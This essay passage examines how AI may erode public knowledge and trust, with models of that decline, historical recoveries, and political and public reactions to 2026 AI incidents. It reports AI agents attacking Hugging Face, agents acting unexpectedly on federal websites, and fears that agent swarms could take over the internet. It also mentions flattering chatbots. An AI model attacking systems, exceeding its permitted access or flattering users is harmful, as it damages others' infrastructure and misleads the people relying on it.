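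Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, turn some of these loops into equations. They draw on research suggesting that people who rely on AI tools engage less with the task, and that models trained repeatedly on AI output produce less varied output. Their equations combine these effects by tracking people's thinking ability (H), the quality of the information that society shares (Q), and the capability of AI models (M). The variable u is the share of their mental work that people hand over to AI, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

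change in H = a(1 − u) − buH + r₁

change in Q = cH − dA + r₂

change in M = eQ − fS + r₃

Here A is the effect of AI-generated content on shared information, and it grows with both reliance and capability (A = αuM). S is the resulting noise in training data (S = βA). The letters a to f are positive constants. The last term in each line represents outside help, such as education for people, curation for data and better engineering for models.

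Human ability falls when the skill people lose through disuse, buH, exceeds what practice and education restore, a(1 − u) + r₁. Shared information gets worse when the harm from AI content, dA, exceeds what human contributions and curation can offset, cH + r₂.

If a and b are both 1 and education is left out, human ability settles at (1 − u)/u, which is 4 when reliance on AI is 20 percent and 0.25 when it is 80 percent. The damage is reversible, because ability would climb back to 4 if people returned to 20 percent reliance. But recovery would be slower than the decline, because ability approaches its new level at a speed proportional to reliance. If one unit of time is a year, ability would fall halfway to the lower level in about ten months at 80 percent reliance. After settling there, it would take about three and a half years to climb halfway back at 20 percent. A society could therefore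 still be recovering when a major decision arrived.

These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. In the model, handing any work to AI reduces human ability, but in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who asked for hints did about as well afterwards as people who had worked alone. The model also implies that human ability would grow without limit if people didn't rely on AI at all, which is absurd. AI capability does not appear in the equation for human ability, so the loop is complete only if better AI changes how much people rely on it, but reliance is fixed in the model.

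Wu and colleagues also describe a threshold of reliance beyond which a healthy society tips into decline, but their equations contain no such tipping point. At any fixed level of reliance above zero, the equations have a single stable equilibrium, and greater reliance lowers human ability smoothly. The threshold in the simulation only marks where the curve for information quality changes most sharply. Wu and colleagues say they did not intend the model as a validated description of society, and its constants are not measurements. The model shows how lasting damage could arise but gives no reason to expect a sudden collapse.

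### How societies recover

People can learn to discount fakes. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* readers who had struggled to spot AI pictures made more visits to a newspaper they trusted. But discounting fakes corrects false beliefs without restoring trust, and it may lower trust further.

Institutions can change their rules, as the STOC conference did when AI made papers easier to write. Better tools may also help, and some of their benefits could last. Forethought expects that if software highlights manipulative language, politicians will switch to subtler language, but the origin of a document or image would remain hard to fake.

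Events also correct some false beliefs. Voters who have the wrong closing time for a polling station learn of the mistake when they arrive too late, but they may never learn that they were wrong about whether a pause in AI development would help.

Forethought accepts that such forces have limited past damage. Spreading falsehoods used to require many willing helpers, and heavy distortion provoked opposition. Forethought fears that AI will replace the helpers and change what people read faster than people and institutions can adapt. This is a reason to expect slower recovery than in the past, but the past is hard to interpret.

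European printers in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries sold manuals for hunting witches as well as works of astronomy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that belief in witches led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe. Printing eventually helped scholars correct one another, but the first scientific journals did not appear until 1665, about two centuries after Gutenberg's press. Printing may not deserve so much credit or blame, since the worst witch hunts came more than a century after its invention, amid religious conflict and failed harvests.

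The United States responded more quickly to radio. Commercial broadcasting began there in 1920, and Congress created a licensing commission in 1927. In 1939, after the priest Charles Coughlin had broadcast antisemitic propaganda to a huge audience, the broadcasters' association restricted the sale of airtime for controversial views, and he was off the air within about a year. In Germany, the Nazis took over an existing state-controlled radio system in 1933 and silenced the institutions that might have corrected what it broadcast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that fascism was defeated by war rather than by argument.

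One reading is that societies recover within years if independent institutions survive. Another is that the quality of those institutions explains both outcomes, and radio itself made little difference. Either way, the American record is some reason to hope that institutions can adapt within two decades, though it is less reassuring if the main decisions about AI come within two years.

### The warnings of 2026

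Many people who worry about AI hope that a warning shot will overcome confusion and distrust. Several events in the second half of 2026 were candidates. In July, agents built on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, and that security researchers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI and reach many of its algorithmic secrets.

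Some people in power reacted quickly. The AI Kill Switch Act followed within days of the July attack becoming public, but then stalled in committee. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. He cited the attack and AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and worried that such a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, as reported in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI supported slowing down and asked the government to help with international coordination.

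In *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits*, Ingham (2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown but said guardrails could be added. The next day, 14 September, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) describes how Trump grouped the warnings with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. His AI adviser David Sacks and Sacks's podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" linked to the election season.

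Later that month Trump still wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his position with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Trump then hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its stated purpose was to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026).

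In a CBS interview broadcast on 8 November, Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails," and sounded open to working with Democrats on them. He added that regulation must not leave the United States far behind China. He did not say which safeguards he would accept (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026).

The timing of Trump's apparent change of mind fits the election better than the incidents. His harshest statements came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, while the interview aired five days after Republicans lost more than 40 House seats and at least seven Senate seats. CBS News' *10 takeaways from Trump's 60 Minutes interview* (2026) reports that he also admitted "bad messaging" on the economy and said his immigration crackdown had been "too tough" at times. Since he softened on several unrelated subjects in one interview, he was probably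 responding to something broader than AI. His remark about guardrails also resembled what he had said on 13 September.

The incidents could still have influenced Trump indirectly, by turning voters against his position. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) reported before the election that he disagreed with much of his own party on AI. But voters were also considering the economy and a war with Iran, and nobody has shown that AI decided the result.

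### What the public did with the warnings

The incidents do not seem to have made Americans much more worried, perhaps because most were worried already. The share who thought AI was moving too fast barely changed between Pew's poll in February and AP-NORC's in late September, after the attack on Hugging Face and Amodei's essay. The polls used different samples, however, so a small change might not show up in the comparison.

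Trump's posts did not persuade most voters that the danger was invented. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll in which 60 percent of the electorate thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". In another, 17 percent of Trump's voters and 17 percent of Harris's thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. By October most voters wanted new regulations and thought the administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). Public distrust and polarization had therefore not prevented most people from hearing the warnings. The obstacle came later, in turning widespread concern into a law.

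Distrust can still make a particular warning less persuasive. Suppose two legislators each think there is a 50 percent chance that a new model is dangerous, and its maker then asks for a halt. The first believes companies are four times as likely to ask for a halt when the danger is real, so her estimate rises to 80 percent. The second believes companies stage such warnings whether or not there is danger, so his estimate stays at 50 percent. Trump was suspicious of a warning because it went against the speakers' own interest, which most people would treat as a sign of sincerity. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that might bankrupt them.

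This is good evidence that partisanship can weaken the effect of a warning shot, at least among leaders, but it is not evidence that AI caused the damage. Trump and his allies used social media posts, a podcast and a phone call to a conference, and did not need fabricated video.

Whether people believe the next warning may also depend on who issues it. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence is an independent division of the US Commerce Department that works on AI safety. As of November, officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If people came to think the White House could influence the centre's findings, fewer would believe its next warning or reassurance.

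*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes that societies agree in advance on a clear trigger, such as the point at which AI does half the work of machine learning researchers. Otherwise, if progress is gradual, there may never be a moment when everyone accepts that something serious is happening. An agreed trigger would also be harder to dismiss as a political stunt. But people would still have to trust whoever measured whether it had been reached. Anthropic said in September that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development, and outsiders could argue for months about how close that is to doing half the work.

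### Early or late

If transformative AI arrives soon, today's AI has little time to damage public knowledge and trust, and society has little time to repair the damage. Suppose AI adds d points of damage each year, and society repairs a share r of the existing damage over the same year. The damage after t years is then:

(d/r) × (1 − (1 − r)^t)

| Repaired each year | Damage after 2 years | Damage after 10 years |
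|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 points | 13.0 points |
| 50% | 3.0 points | 4.0 points |

The table assumes 2 points of new damage a year. The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. If the decisions come in two years, the speed of repair hardly matters, because most of the damage is recent. The fourth link is then almost sure to hold, but the damage is small. If the decisions come in ten years, a society that recovers slowly will have more than three times as much damage as one that recovers quickly.

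Anyone who expects advanced AI very soon should therefore worry less about slow erosion of public knowledge and trust and more about a sudden shock just before a decision, such as a forged recording in the week of a vote. Slow damage to schools, newspapers and habits of trust is a greater concern for those who expect advanced AI in the 2040s, though they also have more reason to hope that people will adapt.

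Damage can also have lasting effects through the decisions made before it is repaired. American senators elected in November 2026 will keep their seats until January 2033. If false beliefs decided one of those races, the winner would still be voting on AI treaties years after voters learned the truth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same point about company leaders, who also tend to stay in their posts for years, and about early rules. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons that may still apply when AI is far more capable.

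### Disruption during rapid progress

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, focuses less on today's chatbots than on what very advanced AI could do to public reasoning during a period of extremely fast progress, which it calls "epistemic disruption". AI might argue for any falsehood as skillfully as a team of the best lawyers and lobbyists. It might also search for ideologies that spread well, including ones that teach believers to reinterpret contrary evidence. And research done by AI might uncover truths as unsettling as the theory of evolution once was. People might refuse to take those truths seriously when they most needed to change their plans.

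Institutions designed for slower change would have to cope with all this. Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight in January 2025 and took more than 16 months to issue a fuller one of his own. If progress ran at ten times the normal pace, as MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, 16 months would bring more than 13 years' worth of progress.

If the worst disruption comes during an intelligence explosion, today's damage matters mainly because it affects the condition societies are in when that period begins. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people's existing knowledge and beliefs may not adapt fast enough once it has begun. But they expect AI's overall effect on reasoning to be positive, because it could check facts, forecast events and give better advice than people can. In *Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse*, a blogger gives a 70 percent chance of a far more severe breakdown during such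 a period, but has only 30 percent confidence in the essay's more specific claims and calls much of its language overly dramatic. There has never been an intelligence explosion, so none of these estimates is based on experience of one.

Better AI could also make it unnecessary to repair the damage early. If superintelligence turns out well, people could ask it to fix public reasoning, and if it takes over, public reasoning will no longer matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems. For example, if AI will soon speed up drug discovery enormously, there is little to gain from searching for drugs now by older methods.

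They would start early on a problem if it arises before AI can help with it, if people can solve it only during a period that will soon end, or if the work would give decision-makers useful AI advice sooner. They think public reasoning may meet the first condition, because AI might be able to disrupt it before anyone can use AI to govern the disruption. Evidence from 2026 is consistent with that order. AI models were already more persuasive than champion debaters, while most of the chatbots the Brennan Center tested could not recognise AI-made images.

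The third condition is the clearest way today's damage could affect later decisions, because good AI advice helps only if leaders and the public accept it. Many civil servants in sensitive jobs can't easily use the best models, and officials may distrust advice they find unfamiliar or dislike. If years of flattering chatbots and convincing fakes have taught people to distrust everything from an AI, they may reject an accurate warning from a reliable system. People who have learned to trust every answer may instead accept bad advice.

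MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest slowing the fastest phase to give people more time. A country with a comfortable lead could proceed carefully, and an international requirement to test models before release would slow everyone. They also suggest starting the period of rapid progress sooner, so that it unfolds more gradually. That would give people longer to adapt once it had begun, but less time beforehand to repair any damage AI had already done.
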